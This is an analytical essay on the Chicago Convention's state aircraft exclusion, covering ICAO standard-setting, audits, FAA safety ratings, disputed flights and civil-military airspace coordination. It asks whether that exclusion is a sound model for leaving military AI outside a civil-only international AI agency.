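# The state aircraft exclusion in the Chicago Convention as a precedent for an international AI agency

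## The Chicago Convention, ICAO and the question for AI

The *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* underpins international air travel. Fifty-two states signed it on 7 December 1944, and it came into force on 4 April 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets common standards for pilots' licences, airworthiness, air traffic control and other matters, and it audits how well governments supervise flying. Its standards do not cover air forces because Article 3 limits the Convention to civil aircraft and excludes "state aircraft", meaning aircraft used in military, customs and police services.

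The security and transport scholar Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi (2025), in *Do You Know What's in Your Skies?*, describes civil aviation governance as a long-standing model for international cooperation. Some proposals for an international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) borrow ICAO's design, including its exclusion of the military. How far aviation supports leaving the military out depends on what the Chicago Convention's state aircraft exclusion covers and how the rules around it work.

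### Sovereign airspace and the text of Article 3

Under Article 1, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory", and territory includes the adjacent territorial waters. Under Article 6, an airline may therefore run a scheduled service into or over a foreign country only with that country's permission. Article 5 gives unscheduled civil flights more freedom to enter or cross a country's airspace, though that country can still require them to land. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, the rules established under the Convention apply.

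Article 3 then separates two groups of aircraft, in four short paragraphs:

- Article 3(a) makes the Convention "applicable only to civil aircraft". ICAO's standards on airworthiness or crew licensing therefore do not bind a fighter or its pilot.
- Article 3(b) identifies state aircraft as those "used in military, customs and police services". The treaty contains no separate definition of a civil aircraft, and lawyers disagree about what "used in" covers.
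- Article 3(c) forbids state aircraft to fly over another state's territory, or land there, without authorization "by special agreement or otherwise". A military transport needs clearance from each foreign country on its route.
- Article 3(d) obliges states, when they issue regulations for their state aircraft, to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft". A defence ministry may write its own flying rules, but it has to take airliners into account when it does.

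The exclusion is narrower than Article 3(a) alone suggests. ICAO's technical standards do not apply to military aircraft, but the states that operate them still accept two duties. Article 3(c) is a flat prohibition that protects governments from one another's air forces. Article 3(d), which protects passengers, is much weaker. It does not define how much regard states must have for the safety of civil aircraft, and it gives ICAO no power to approve or reject a military regulation. The 1944 text also had no express ban on shooting at an airliner. States adopted one, Article 3 bis, in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007.

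Other articles of the Chicago Convention also deal with military matters. A state may close parts of its airspace for reasons of military necessity (Article 9), and civil aircraft on international flights may carry munitions over a country only with its permission (Article 35). Article 89 goes furthest, making the Convention largely a set of rules for peacetime. In war, the Convention does not restrict the freedom of action of the states affected, including neutrals, and the same applies to a state that declares a national emergency and notifies ICAO's Council.

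### How an ICAO standard takes effect

ICAO can influence how aircraft are flown only through governments. It does not license pilots or certify aircraft or airlines. Under Articles 31 and 32, the state that registers an aircraft issues or validates its airworthiness certificate and its crew's licences. In Impactpool's *ICAO*, a profile on a recruitment site, the agency compares itself in this respect with INTERPOL, which is not an international police force.

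A standard starts in ICAO's Council, made up of 36 states (21 in the 1944 text) elected by the Assembly of all members. A technical body, the Air Navigation Commission, recommends changes to existing standards. The Council adopts new annexes to the Convention by a two-thirds vote, and an annex or amendment normally takes effect within three months unless a majority of member states register disapproval. No state has to ratify it. This gives ICAO considerable power, although the agency often says it has none. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and it says a standard usually takes about two years from proposal to adoption. Hinata-Yamaguchi, writing about drones, asks how certification can move from hardware, which stays fairly stable, to software that may change its behaviour as it learns. Anyone writing standards for AI models that took two years to adopt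 would face the same difficulty.

Governments then have to write the standard into national law, because an airline answers to national regulations. ICAO calls interpreting and implementing its standards a sovereign responsibility of states. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or wants a different rule, may depart from it under Article 38 as long as it notifies ICAO at once. The Council then informs every other member. When ICAO amends a standard, states have sixty days to give notice. According to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*, a paper for its 38th Assembly, the duty to notify covers Standards but not Recommended Practices.

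Under Article 33, states that take this way out risk losing foreign recognition of their certificates and licences. States must recognise one another's certificates and licences only where the issuing state's requirements are equal to or above ICAO's minimum standards. A Brazilian airliner can land in Lisbon on a Brazilian certificate because Portugal is obliged to recognise it. If Brazil's requirements fell below the minimum, Portugal would no longer have that obligation.

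Other governments therefore need to know whether a state applies its aviation laws in practice, and ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme gives them evidence. The auditors examine the state's civil aviation authority and do not audit airlines directly. They look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system and put a standard list of questions to each state. The resulting score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily. If auditors find that a state lets an operator continue without meeting minimum requirements, and the risk to international aviation is immediate, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives the details to all its members, who decide for themselves how to respond.

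By January 2025 the programme had carried out audit activities in 187 states, 97% of ICAO's membership, but these activities are infrequent. The programme's newsletter, *USOAP Insight* (2026), records 20 activities and 7 postponements for 2025, with 2,862 findings identified and 985 closed. Even if every activity had covered a different state, a full round at that pace would take more than nine years. Serkan Simitcioglu, the ICAO official who leads the monitoring work, acknowledges in the newsletter a need to explore time limits for old audit results, but ICAO has not yet made a decision.

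### Enforcement through market access

The Convention has few penalties. If the Council rules that an airline is defying a final decision in a dispute, member states must keep that airline out of their airspace (Article 87). The Assembly must also suspend the vote of any state in default under the Convention's chapter on disputes (Article 88). When Belarus was accused in May 2021 of forcing a passenger plane to divert, Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) pointed out that ICAO had no power to close Belarusian airspace or impose any other sanction.

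The pressure comes from large markets, above all the United States. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs a separate assessment of foreign governments, which FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes as a test of a country's ability to meet ICAO standards and not of individual airlines. The FAA uses ICAO's eight critical elements:

1. primary aviation legislation
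2. specific operating regulations
3. a state civil aviation system with oversight functions
4. qualified and trained technical staff
5. technical guidance and safety-critical information
6. licensing, certification and approval
7. surveillance
8. resolution of safety concerns

A country that passes gets Category 1, and its airlines may seek direct service to the United States or carry an American airline's flight codes (code-sharing). A country that does not meet ICAO standards gets Category 2. In a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), the FAA said that once it notifies a country of a safety concern and a coming reassessment, it will hold that country's direct services and code-shares at current levels. According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, a reference entry on the programme, if the country cannot correct the deficiencies in reasonable time, the FAA recommends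 that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke the economic authority of that country's airlines to operate.

Mexico shows how the mechanism works on a large aviation country. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), the ratings list of April 2025, listed Mexico in Category 1, and Bangladesh and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. The FAA finished a new assessment of Mexico on 14 August 2026. unomasuno's *FAA terminó la evaluación aérea de México, podría perder categoría 1* (2026) reported that a downgrade would stop Mexican airlines from expanding their routes to the United States, as happened in 2021. The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reported that by October the auditors had found 21 gaps in Mexico's oversight, which the government had until December to close.

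The FAA credits the programme with a large effect. Its first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the authorities it examined, while by 2022 about 90% of rated countries held Category 1. This comparison probably overstates the programme's effect, because the FAA has removed inactive countries from the list since 2013. The later figure therefore leaves out states whose airlines neither fly to the United States nor share codes with American carriers and whose regulators have little contact with the FAA. The American market also has the least influence over those states. Some improvement is still plausible, and the incentive is clear.

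Sovereignty helps states enforce common rules because each state controls entry to its airspace and can make entry conditional on compliance. But this works only on operators that want to enter and do business. An air force does not depend on ticket sales, so the threat of losing the American market gives it no reason to follow ICAO standards. Even if states removed Article 3(a), the system would have little means of enforcing rules on military flying.

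### Frontier models and the three tests of the precedent

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an ICAO-like body that would certify states for their oversight of civilian AI. It defines frontier AI partly by danger, as broadly trained models "with capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety". This definition would exclude a highly capable but harmless model, and might include an older model that had become dangerous when used by new people.

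Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to input. A base model is the trained general-purpose model before anyone adapts it for a particular customer or task. A hospital might adapt one to summarise patients' records, and an army might adapt the same one to sort intelligence reports. Each could train the model further, or only add its own instructions and connect the model to its own databases. If neither trained it further, both would be running identical weights.

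Weights are also easy to copy. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Trager and colleagues point out, so firms and states that could never train a frontier model can use one once they have access to it. Some developers publish their models openly, others sell access online, and Trager and colleagues warn that outsiders may in future copy proprietary systems against their creators' wishes. When an air force takes over an airliner, the airline visibly has one aircraft fewer, but an army can start using a hospital's model without the hospital losing it or necessarily ever finding out.

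Could an international agency govern civilian AI and leave military AI out, as ICAO does with aircraft? The aviation arrangement has lasted about eighty years, which is evidence that an exclusion of this kind can coexist with a successful civil regime. This is weak evidence by itself, because the exclusion may have lasted because of features of aircraft that AI models lack. The exclusion is a useful precedent only if it passes three tests in aviation, and passes them for reasons that also apply to AI.

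One test is whether governments can tell which side of the line a given case falls on, and agree often enough for the rules to work. Some hard cases at the edge are tolerable, since every legal category has them. It is a problem if ordinary cases are hard to classify, or if a government can move an activity out of the agency's reach just by relabelling it.

The exclusion must also not undermine the rules. ICAO's standards exist to keep passengers alive, and a military jet that crosses an airway can kill them even if the airline follows every rule. Leaving such a jet unregulated is defensible only if something else limits the danger, whether a duty like the one in Article 3(d), ordinary military caution, or physical separation. The equivalent danger for AI is that a model outside the agency's authority causes the harm the civilian rules are meant to prevent, for instance because someone steals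 its weights or because it acts in ways its operators did not intend.

The last test is whether states can repair the arrangement when it fails. Under Article 94 of the Chicago Convention, two-thirds of the Assembly must approve an amendment and at least two-thirds of all member states must then ratify it. The amendment binds only the states that ratify it. This process is slow, and it helps only if states notice the failure while they still have time to act. A destroyed airliner leaves wreckage and a passenger list, but a failure inside a classified AI programme might leave no evidence that another government could cite.

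## How an aircraft is classed as civil or state

### The Nine Rules of 1922

Governments first tried to tell military aircraft from civil ones by their technical features. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to have a military or naval air force, so the Allies had to decide which German aeroplanes the ban covered. Three international committees of air experts met in Paris, Geneva and Washington between 1919 and 1922 and debated how civil and military aviation were related. According to ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), each committee concluded independently that any way of stopping people from converting civil aviation to military use would also hold back civil aviation.

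In 1920 the Allies' Supreme Council asked one of the committees to write rules anyway. The committee pointed to its earlier report and replied that the task was impossible, but the Council insisted. After several months of debate the committee produced the "Nine Rules", which came into force on 5 May 1922. Milde's *"Rendition Flights" and International Air Law* (2008) gives the main limits. A single-seat aircraft counted as military if its engine exceeded 60 horsepower. So did any aircraft that could climb above 4,000 metres with a full load, fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour, or carry more than 600 kilograms, including the pilot, mechanic and instruments. The Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (March 1922) reported that Germany would have to destroy aircraft above the limits but could build and export the others, under a permanent control commission.

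The limits did not separate civil from military aircraft. Germany soon protested that much of the civil equipment the Allies flew over its territory was military under the Rules. Speed and lifting capacity are as useful for carrying mail as for carrying bombs. Critics also objected at the time that an aeroplane needs spare engine power to fly safely in bad weather. Governments later abandoned the Rules. Milde, a former director of ICAO's Legal Bureau, concludes that technical features alone will never show whether an aircraft is civil or military. A compute threshold, which sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, would be a similar technical test.

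### From the Paris Convention to Article 3

The Paris Convention of 1919, the forerunner of the Chicago Convention, classed aircraft by the service they were used in and who commanded them. Under Article 30, state aircraft were military aircraft and those "exclusively employed in State service", such as posts, customs and police. All others were private. The article also required that state aircraft be treated as private unless they were military, customs or police aircraft. A government mail plane was therefore a state aircraft by definition but had to follow the same rules as an airline's plane. Article 31 added that an aircraft was military if its commander was in military service and had been assigned to command it. This test was fairly easy to apply, since an official at the airfield could ask who the commander was and who had assigned them.

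At the Chicago conference in 1944, the United States proposed defining a civil aircraft as any aircraft other than a military, naval, customs or police aircraft. Canada's draft kept the Paris wording. On 10 November the subcommittee referred the matter to a drafting committee under John Cobb Cooper of the United States and suggested, among other things, that it define military aircraft. The committee produced what is now Article 3, which does not define military aircraft. It left no official record of its reasons, although Milde notes that delegates adopted the text after considerable consultation with the American and British military authorities.

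Article 3 of the Chicago Convention dropped two parts of the Paris test. It does not mention the commander, and it omits the word "exclusively", which had kept part-time customs and police aircraft out of the state category. The remaining test is whether an aircraft is "used in" military, customs or police services.

In a study published in 1949, which ICAO's Secretariat later quoted, Cooper wrote that the Convention was "purposely less definite than some of its predecessors". He explained that the drafters knew their language was vague and thought it more practical than another attempt to define classes such as military aircraft. In his account, an aircraft was a state aircraft if it was actually working for the military, customs or police at the time, and otherwise it was civil. This is one participant's recollection, published about five years after the drafting, and Canada's representative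 told ICAO's Council in 1993 that Cooper's view might have changed in later writings. It is still good evidence that the vagueness was deliberate, because Cooper chaired the committee that drafted the wording.

If an aircraft is classed by its use, it can change class from one flight to the next even if the machine, its owner and its registration stay the same. This test works best when an aircraft does one thing at a time. A hospital and an army can run copies of the same AI model at the same time, so a use test for AI would have to class each use rather than the model.

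### The use test in ICAO's 1993 study

The international federation of airline pilots, IFALPA, pressed ICAO to make the test clearer because it was worried about civilian crews flying airline-style operations abroad in what turn out to be state aircraft. It raised the matter at three sessions of ICAO's Assembly. At the second, states rejected its proposal by 25 votes to 21, with 12 abstentions. At the third, in 1992, they agreed to ask for a study. ICAO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, completed the study in 1993, and it went to the Legal Committee in 1994.

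The Secretariat took it as settled that an aircraft's use decides whether it is civil or state. Ownership, registration, markings and call sign matter only as evidence of use. But the Secretariat found three problems in the wording of Article 3(b).

Lawyers disagree about whether an aircraft used in a military, customs or police service can ever be civil. Article 3(b) says such aircraft "shall be deemed" state aircraft. Some lawyers, including Milde, treat this as a rebuttable presumption, which holds only until someone proves otherwise. The Secretariat disagreed, arguing that drafters who wanted exceptions would have written "may be deemed". Under the presumption view, a government could admit that an aircraft was in military service and still produce evidence that it was civil, but under the Secretariat's view the admission would be enough to make it a state aircraft.

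It is also unclear whether the list of three services is complete. Governments use aircraft to carry heads of state, diplomats and mail, to fight fires and to deliver aid. The predominant view is that all of these are civil under the Chicago Convention, and the Secretariat gave several reasons for it:

- The Paris Convention had treated such aircraft as private, and nothing suggests that the drafters at Chicago wanted to change this.
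- States had less to fear from putting them under the new treaty. The commission that ran the Paris system could impose binding rules on every member, while a member of ICAO may notify a difference and depart from a standard.
- Cooper described every aircraft outside the three services as civil.
- Later air law treaties, including the hijacking convention of 1970, exclude only aircraft used in the same three services.

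The opposing argument is that the drafters knew of other state aircraft, and that governments would not have put all of these under such a detailed treaty without an explicit rule. Milde also regards the three services as examples, and would add coastguards, search and rescue, and government transport. The Secretariat's reading is stronger. It is consistent with the earlier treaty and the later ones, and it restricts governments less than it seems to, because the label applies only under the Chicago Convention. A presidential jet can be civil under the Convention and still keep any immunity it has under other law.

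The hardest problem is deciding what "used in" means. The Secretariat proposed considering all the circumstances of a flight and offered eleven factors as a guide. It did not claim that the list was complete, and it gave the factors no fixed weights.

### Applying the eleven factors to a troop charter

Suppose a defence ministry charters an airliner's cabin to take 150 soldiers to an exercise in a friendly country, and the airline sells the spare hold space to a freight company. The flight crosses two other countries on the way.

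| Factor | On this flight | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo | Soldiers' equipment and commercial freight | Both |
| Ownership | A private airline | Civil |
| Control of the operation | The ministry picks the date and destination, and the airline runs the flight | Civil, weakly |
| Passengers | Soldiers, with no seats on sale to the public | State |
| Registration and markings | On the civil register, in airline colours | Civil |
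| Secrecy | Ordinary flight plan and air traffic clearances | Civil |
| Crew | Airline employees | Civil |
| Operator | The airline | Civil |
| Documents | The certificates, licences and log book that civil aircraft must carry | Civil |
| Area of operations | No conflict on the route or at the destination | Civil |
| Customs clearance | Normal | Civil |

Nine of the eleven factors point towards civil status, but the count does not decide the aircraft's status, because most of the nine would be the same if the airline were carrying tourists. The passengers and their equipment are the most direct evidence of what the flight is for. The airline could argue that the army is only a customer, like the freight company, and that under Article 35 even a cargo of munitions does not by itself make an aircraft a state aircraft. A country on the route could answer that moving troops is a military service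 whoever does it. The country's argument would be much stronger if the airline carried no freight and flew the soldiers to a war, although the owner, crew, operator and registration would not change.

ICAO's Secretariat listed part-charters like this among the situations that most often cause doubt, along with civil airliners that move troops in wartime and military aircraft that carry paying passengers. Canada told the Council that the use test was clear enough except for flights with both civil and state purposes. Article 3 has no mixed category, so each country on the route must class the whole flight as either civil or state. The airline is safest asking those countries for permission as if the aircraft were a state aircraft, because an unnecessary request loses some time, while wrongly relying on civil status may lead another government to treat the flight as an intrusion.

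The classification of a flight as civil or state matters less if civil safety standards apply either way. In ICAO's *State/Civil Aircraft Definition and Its Impact on Aviation* (2015), Poland and nine other European states noted that some national laws and some international organisations, including NATO and the European Union, tend to apply civil safety standards when military aircraft carry non-military passengers. The ten states suggested that flights with both civil and state purposes could be treated similarly.

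### What state status changes

Being classed as a state aircraft mainly affects the legal right to enter foreign airspace. A state aircraft needs authorization under Article 3(c) and lacks the freedom of entry that Article 5 gives unscheduled civil flights. Governments usually give this authorization in a treaty or through diplomatic channels, and in Milde's view clearance from an air traffic controller is not enough. If a state aircraft enters without permission, the country whose airspace it entered may intercept it, order it out or force it to land. The government responsible may have to apologise and promise to punish those involved. In serious cases, it may lose the aircraft and the crew may go to prison.

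An aircraft's classification also affects how an accident is investigated. When a civil aircraft crashes abroad, Article 26 and Annex 13 govern the investigation. The Convention does not require governments to follow either when a state aircraft crashes, though they may choose to do so in their own laws. Some governments keep a separate procedure only for military aircraft and investigate accidents involving customs and police aircraft as civil ones.

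The Tokyo Convention of 1963 on offences aboard aircraft, the Hague Convention of 1970 on hijacking and the Montreal Convention of 1971 on sabotage also exclude aircraft used in military, customs or police services. Article 3 bis, a later addition to the Chicago Convention that prohibits using weapons against aircraft in flight, protects only civil aircraft.

Some supposed effects of state status are doubtful. IFALPA's members feared that a state flight might void their insurance, but the Secretariat replied that this depends on the wording of the policy. It also thought that state status would not by itself put a civilian crew under military law or determine the crew's protection under the Geneva Conventions in a war. ICAO's *Legal Committee 36th Session Report* (2015) notes a more ordinary difficulty, that some airports and air navigation providers could not tell whether an aircraft was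 civil or state when they wanted to collect charges from it.

### Disputed flights

On 10 October 1985 American fighters intercepted EgyptAir flight 2843, a Boeing 737 flying from Cairo to Tunis, and made it land in Sicily. Some of the people on board were suspected of links to the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The captain considered the flight a civil VIP charter. The United States told IFALPA that the 737 was a state aircraft, because the flight had an exclusively state purpose, armed military personnel were on board and Egypt had attempted the mission in secret. These are reasonable grounds under the use test, although the aircraft was an airliner with an airline's flight number. Egypt never complained to ICAO, and Milde infers that it accepted the aircraft's state status. But Egypt may have had diplomatic reasons for not complaining, so its silence is weak evidence.

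On 4 February 1986, Israeli fighters intercepted a Libyan Arab Airlines aircraft over international waters and forced it to land. It was flying Syrian government officials from Tripoli to Damascus. Israel argued that it was a state aircraft and that ICAO's Council therefore had no jurisdiction. Libya produced the aircraft's civil registration and airworthiness certificates. Several Council members doubted that the aircraft was civil, but on 28 February the Council condemned Israel for an act against international civil aviation.

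Libya's certificates were poor evidence that the aircraft was civil, since an aircraft on the civil register can still be in military service. A better argument for the Council's conclusion is that carrying government officials is not one of the three services in Article 3(b). The Council may also have had political motives. Milde, who worked at ICAO at the time, writes that the Council frequently "castigated" Israel over incidents in the Middle East. In both cases, the government that sent the fighters was the one that called the aircraft a state aircraft.

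After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA secretly moved terrorism suspects between countries in executive jets. The jets had American civil registrations, some of which changed over time, and one was ostensibly hired from a private company in Massachusetts. Milde concludes that their design, markings, ownership and crew were all typical of civil aircraft, but that their clandestine use in "police/security services" made them state aircraft. The flights therefore needed special permission from every country they crossed, and the operators had misrepresented them in their flight plans.

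This conclusion is easier to reach on Milde's reading of Article 3(b) than on the Secretariat's. An intelligence agency is not obviously a military, customs or police service. If the list of three is complete, the conclusion depends on showing that detaining and moving a suspect is police work, whichever agency does it. That is plausible, but it is not stated in the article. At the Legal Committee's 2015 meeting, a group of delegations seeking clearer criteria gave detainee flights as an example, and said that some states had treated them as civil when they were in fact state flights.

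Under the use test, an aircraft can be classed as civil even if its owner and registration are military. On 3 April 1996, a United States Air Force jet, a military version of the Boeing 737, crashed at Dubrovnik in Croatia with VIP passengers on board. Croatia's accident report classed it as a civil aircraft under Article 3 because the flight had no military purpose. On this view, the Convention applied to it.

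The Chinese balloon that crossed North America in early 2023 was harder to class by the eleven factors, several of which assume a crew and passengers. China said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that the wind had blown off course. The United States said it was for surveillance, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Under the use test, the balloon's class depends on whose service it was in, which could not be determined from its shape. Article 8 requires special authorization for any pilotless aircraft over foreign territory, civil or state. Milde counts balloons as pilotless aircraft, so on his reading this one needed permission to enter even if it was civilian. Other governments can check whether an aircraft has a pilot, but they often cannot check the purpose of its flight.

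### Why ICAO has not adopted an interpretation

ICAO's Secretariat considered three options in 1993. It advised against doing nothing, although it acknowledged the argument that Article 3 had caused no serious practical problems in almost fifty years and that its vagueness allowed useful flexibility.

It also advised against amending Article 3, because new wording would itself need interpretation and changing the scope of the whole Convention might have unforeseen effects on other articles. Ratification looked difficult too, since 121 of the 181 member states at the time would have had to ratify an amendment. Thirteen years after states adopted Article 83 bis in 1980, that amendment had 76 of the 98 ratifications it needed. Article 3 bis had 70 of 102 after nine years.

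The ICAO Secretariat preferred that the Council adopt an official interpretation. Under it, aircraft used in military, customs or police services would be state aircraft and all others would be civil. Governments would consider all the circumstances when deciding which category a flight belonged to. The Secretariat also proposed studying a change to ICAO's standard flight plan so that the operator would declare the status of each flight.

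When the Council discussed the study in November 1993, its members disagreed about whether any clarification would help. Japan reported serious problems with aircraft that governments chartered for humanitarian and United Nations work, and expected more of them. Cameroon wanted the ambiguity removed by the organisation's fiftieth anniversary. Russia's representative said that Aeroflot, the national airline, still called all its aircraft "state" aircraft, although Russia classed them by use and treated them as civil in its dealings with ICAO. Russia did not want each government to interpret the terms for itself, because this had led to "tragic consequences".

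Other members thought the vagueness was an advantage. Ecuador's representative praised the broad wording because it respected national sovereignty, and predicted that an interpretation would leave cases like EgyptAir 2843 unsolved and create conflicts with domestic laws. Argentina called the definition a good one because it left the choice to states. India could accept an interpretation but warned against seeking "mathematical precision". Pakistan would have classed aircraft by registration instead of use, with a right to challenge misuse. This would be far simpler, but a government could then have a military flight classed as civil by putting the aircraft on the civil register, and other states would have to prove the misuse afterwards.

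The Council sent the study to member states and asked the Legal Committee for advice. The Council's President said the Council was not asking the committee to recommend an interpretation, since it was uncertain whether the Council had the power to adopt one or the Assembly would have to. The United States says in ICAO's *Determination of the Status of an Aircraft* (2015) that the committee took no action in 1994.

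Poland and its nine partners reopened the question in 2015. They asked for clearer criteria, rules for mixed flights and an agreed procedure for deciding who determines an aircraft's status. The United States opposed this. It warned against any attempt to regulate state aircraft through ICAO and thought a consensus on the definition very unlikely. The Legal Committee agreed that Article 3(a) and (b) needed no amendment, but could not agree on whether an official interpretation was necessary or desirable. It decided to ask member states what practical problems they had.

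Of the 55 states that replied to ICAO's November 2016 questionnaire, 47 raised no question or concern about aircraft status, according to ICAO's *Examen d'autres points inscrits au programme général des travaux du Comité juridique* (2018). Four wanted an amendment, and three wanted ICAO to endorse an interpretation along the lines of the 1993 study. ICAO's *Determination of the status of an aircraft* reports that in 2018 the Legal Committee noted that the study was still relevant, recommended that states cooperate on operational problems, and took the item off its work programme. The item was still absent from the programme in ICAO's *Review of the General Work Programme of the Legal Committee* (2026), which the Secretariat prepared in July for the committee's October session. Governments therefore have the study as guidance but no official interpretation from ICAO.

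The questionnaire is the best evidence that governments can classify ordinary flights as civil or state. A scheduled airliner full of holidaymakers is clearly civil and a fighter on patrol is clearly state, without any need to consider the eleven factors. The evidence is limited because fewer than a third of ICAO's members replied, and a government that benefits from the vagueness has no reason to report it as a problem. But if doubtful flights were common enough to disrupt everyday aviation, more states would probably have complained.

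### Who decides, and who gains from a wrong label

No authority decides an aircraft's status for everyone. The operator first classes the flight in its flight plan, which can mark it as military or, since at least 2007, as engaged in military, customs or police services. The country it flies over has sovereignty over its airspace, so it may class the aircraft under its own law, whatever the operator declared. However, ICAO's Secretariat thought that a government that accepts a flight as civil, knowing all the facts, might in some circumstances be unable to call it a state flight later.

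The Secretariat wanted the operator to make the declaration because the operator usually knows most about the flight. This is sensible for an airline that wants to obey the rules, but it does not protect against an operator working for an intelligence agency. ICAO's Council can examine a complaint afterwards, although, as the Libyan case showed, the parties may first dispute whether the aircraft was civil and therefore whether the Council has jurisdiction. The Council's members are also governments, with allies and interests of their own.

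A government that passes off a state flight as civil can cross other countries without asking permission and is less likely to attract attention. If it is discovered, it can point to the registration and the flight plan. A government that has intercepted an aircraft gains from calling it a state aircraft, because this removes the protections of civil status and allows the government to contest ICAO's competence. Most of the risk falls on the crew, who may not know what kind of flight they are on, and on any passengers.

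Milde points out that the countries under the flight path can check a flight by insisting on a clear flight plan, searching the aircraft when it lands or leaves, and inspecting its passenger list and travel documents. They can do this only if the aircraft enters their airspace or uses their airports, and a government that quietly approves of a secret flight has no reason to check.

Civil aircraft have rights of passage that state aircraft lack, so a government with something to hide usually wants its aircraft classed as civil. Governments could have the opposite incentive under an AI agency with a civil-only mandate, meaning legal authority over civilian AI alone. Civil status would expose an AI developer to the agency's standards and, through its national regulator, to inspection. A government could protect a favoured developer from both by calling the developer's work military, and it would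 lose little by doing so unless civil status also brought something valuable, such as access to foreign markets.

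## How military and civil flights share the same airspace

ICAO's standards do not bind the crew of a state flight, but the aircraft still shares airspace with airliners. Article 3(d) is the Chicago Convention's main protection against collisions between them. In practice, they stay apart largely because military units and civil controllers coordinate every day, under arrangements that the Convention does not describe.

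### The due regard duty

Sweden proposed Article 3(d) at the Chicago conference. Read literally, it is a duty about how states write rules, because it applies to them "when issuing regulations for their state aircraft". A government would breach it if its rules took no account of airliners. If a sensible rule exists and one pilot ignores it, the pilot has broken national rules, but it is less clear that the state has broken Article 3(d). Maluf-Mas, writing in the *American University International Law Review*, reads the clause more broadly, as a duty to ensure through regulation that state aircraft do not endanger civil ones.

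Civil controllers usually keep two airliners in cruise at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Article 3(d) sets no such minimum, and it does not require military crews to talk to a controller or make their aircraft visible to civil systems. Each government therefore decides what due regard means for its own forces. In guidance quoted by Maluf-Mas, ICAO's European office complains that this has led to "a wide diversity of military regulations".

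### How the United States defines it

The Department of Defense's *Use of International Airspace by U.S. Military Aircraft* (2015) turns the phrase into orders for aircrews. The department still listed the instruction in its index in October 2025. The instruction covers airspace that belongs to no state, which the United States considers to begin at most 12 nautical miles from a coast.

American military aircraft must follow ICAO flight procedures there whenever this is practical and compatible with the mission. Routine flights from one place to another normally do so. Commanders may depart from the procedures for military contingencies, classified or politically sensitive missions, ordinary aircraft carrier operations and some training. They are then responsible for keeping clear of everyone else, and they must meet at least one of five conditions:

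- The aircraft flies in weather clear enough for its crew to see other traffic. If it is a drone, its commander or an observer must also keep the airspace around it in direct sight.
- Operational needs require flying in poorer visibility for a time, and the commander judges the risk to other aircraft acceptable.
- A surveillance station on the surface or in the air watches the aircraft and the airspace around it continuously, and stays in contact with the commander.
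- A crewed aircraft carries radar good enough to keep it apart from other aircraft.
- A drone carries a system that its military service has certified for the same purpose.

These five conditions are much more definite than Article 3(d). An inspector could check whether a radar was working or whether a surveillance station was in contact with the crew. But the second condition depends on the commander's judgement, and a crew needs to satisfy only one of the five. The conditions set no minimum distance and don't require the crew to use a transponder, which signals an aircraft's position to civil radar and other aircraft. A crew could switch the transponder off in a clear sky and still meet the first condition, relying on eyesight alone to avoid a collision. If two jets fly towards each other at 450 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so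 a pilot who spots the other jet five nautical miles away has 20 seconds to react.

The department holds that these procedures fulfil America's obligations under international law. It also holds that the rules of flight information regions do not bind state aircraft in international airspace, though it accepts the regions for civil traffic. ICAO divides the world's airspace into these regions, and one state provides air traffic services in each, often well beyond its own territory. Under this policy, an American crew operating under due regard can fly through international airspace in another country's region without asking its controllers for anything.

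The duty weakens further in a conflict. The instruction allows the procedures to be suspended in war, armed conflict, national emergency, self-defence "or similar military contingencies". The last category is broad enough to include a tense period with no declared war, when military flying near civil routes tends to increase. Commanders must still try to minimise the hazard to non-hostile traffic, and the suspension may last no longer than military necessity requires.

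### Coordinating a military activity

If a navy wants to fire missiles at a target at sea for three hours beneath an airliner route, the normal sequence has five steps.

1. **Planning.** The navy looks for an area away from busy routes. The American instruction requires firing areas clear of established oceanic air routes, unless the commander can establish that aircraft are flying above the highest point of the missile's path.
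2. **Consultation.** The unit tells the civil air traffic authority what it plans, where and when. If the area lies in a region that another country manages, it has to contact that country's authority. ICAO's guidance tries to make this happen before the unit announces anything, because an announcement without consultation leaves controllers and airlines to absorb the disruption.
3. **Reservation and warning.** The authority sets aside a block of airspace with fixed boundaries, heights and times, and publishes a notice to pilots.
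4. **Rerouting.** Airlines plan around the block, and controllers direct flights already in the air away from it.
5. **Release.** The unit reports that it has finished, and the authority reopens the route.

A state can close the block of airspace to civil traffic over its own territory but not over the high seas, where its notice is only a warning of danger. Airlines still avoid the block for their own safety, for example during a missile test.

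The third and fifth steps waste a lot of airspace if the military books more than it needs. European governments used to reserve large areas permanently for their air forces, which forced airliners into long detours even when nobody was training. Since the 1990s they have moved to the "flexible use of airspace", in which no area is permanently civil or military and each block goes to whoever needs it that day. A 2005 European Union regulation organises this at three levels. A national civil-military body decides which areas can be reserved and who has priority. A joint cell allocates them the day before and publishes a plan. On the day, controllers and military units open, close or swap areas as their needs change.

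The system gives the air force training areas it can count on and gives airlines shorter routes when those areas are empty, so both have a reason to cooperate. It works best for activities a unit can announce the day before. EU airspace law leaves military operations and training to the member states, so an air force that does not want to disclose a flight can stay outside the system.

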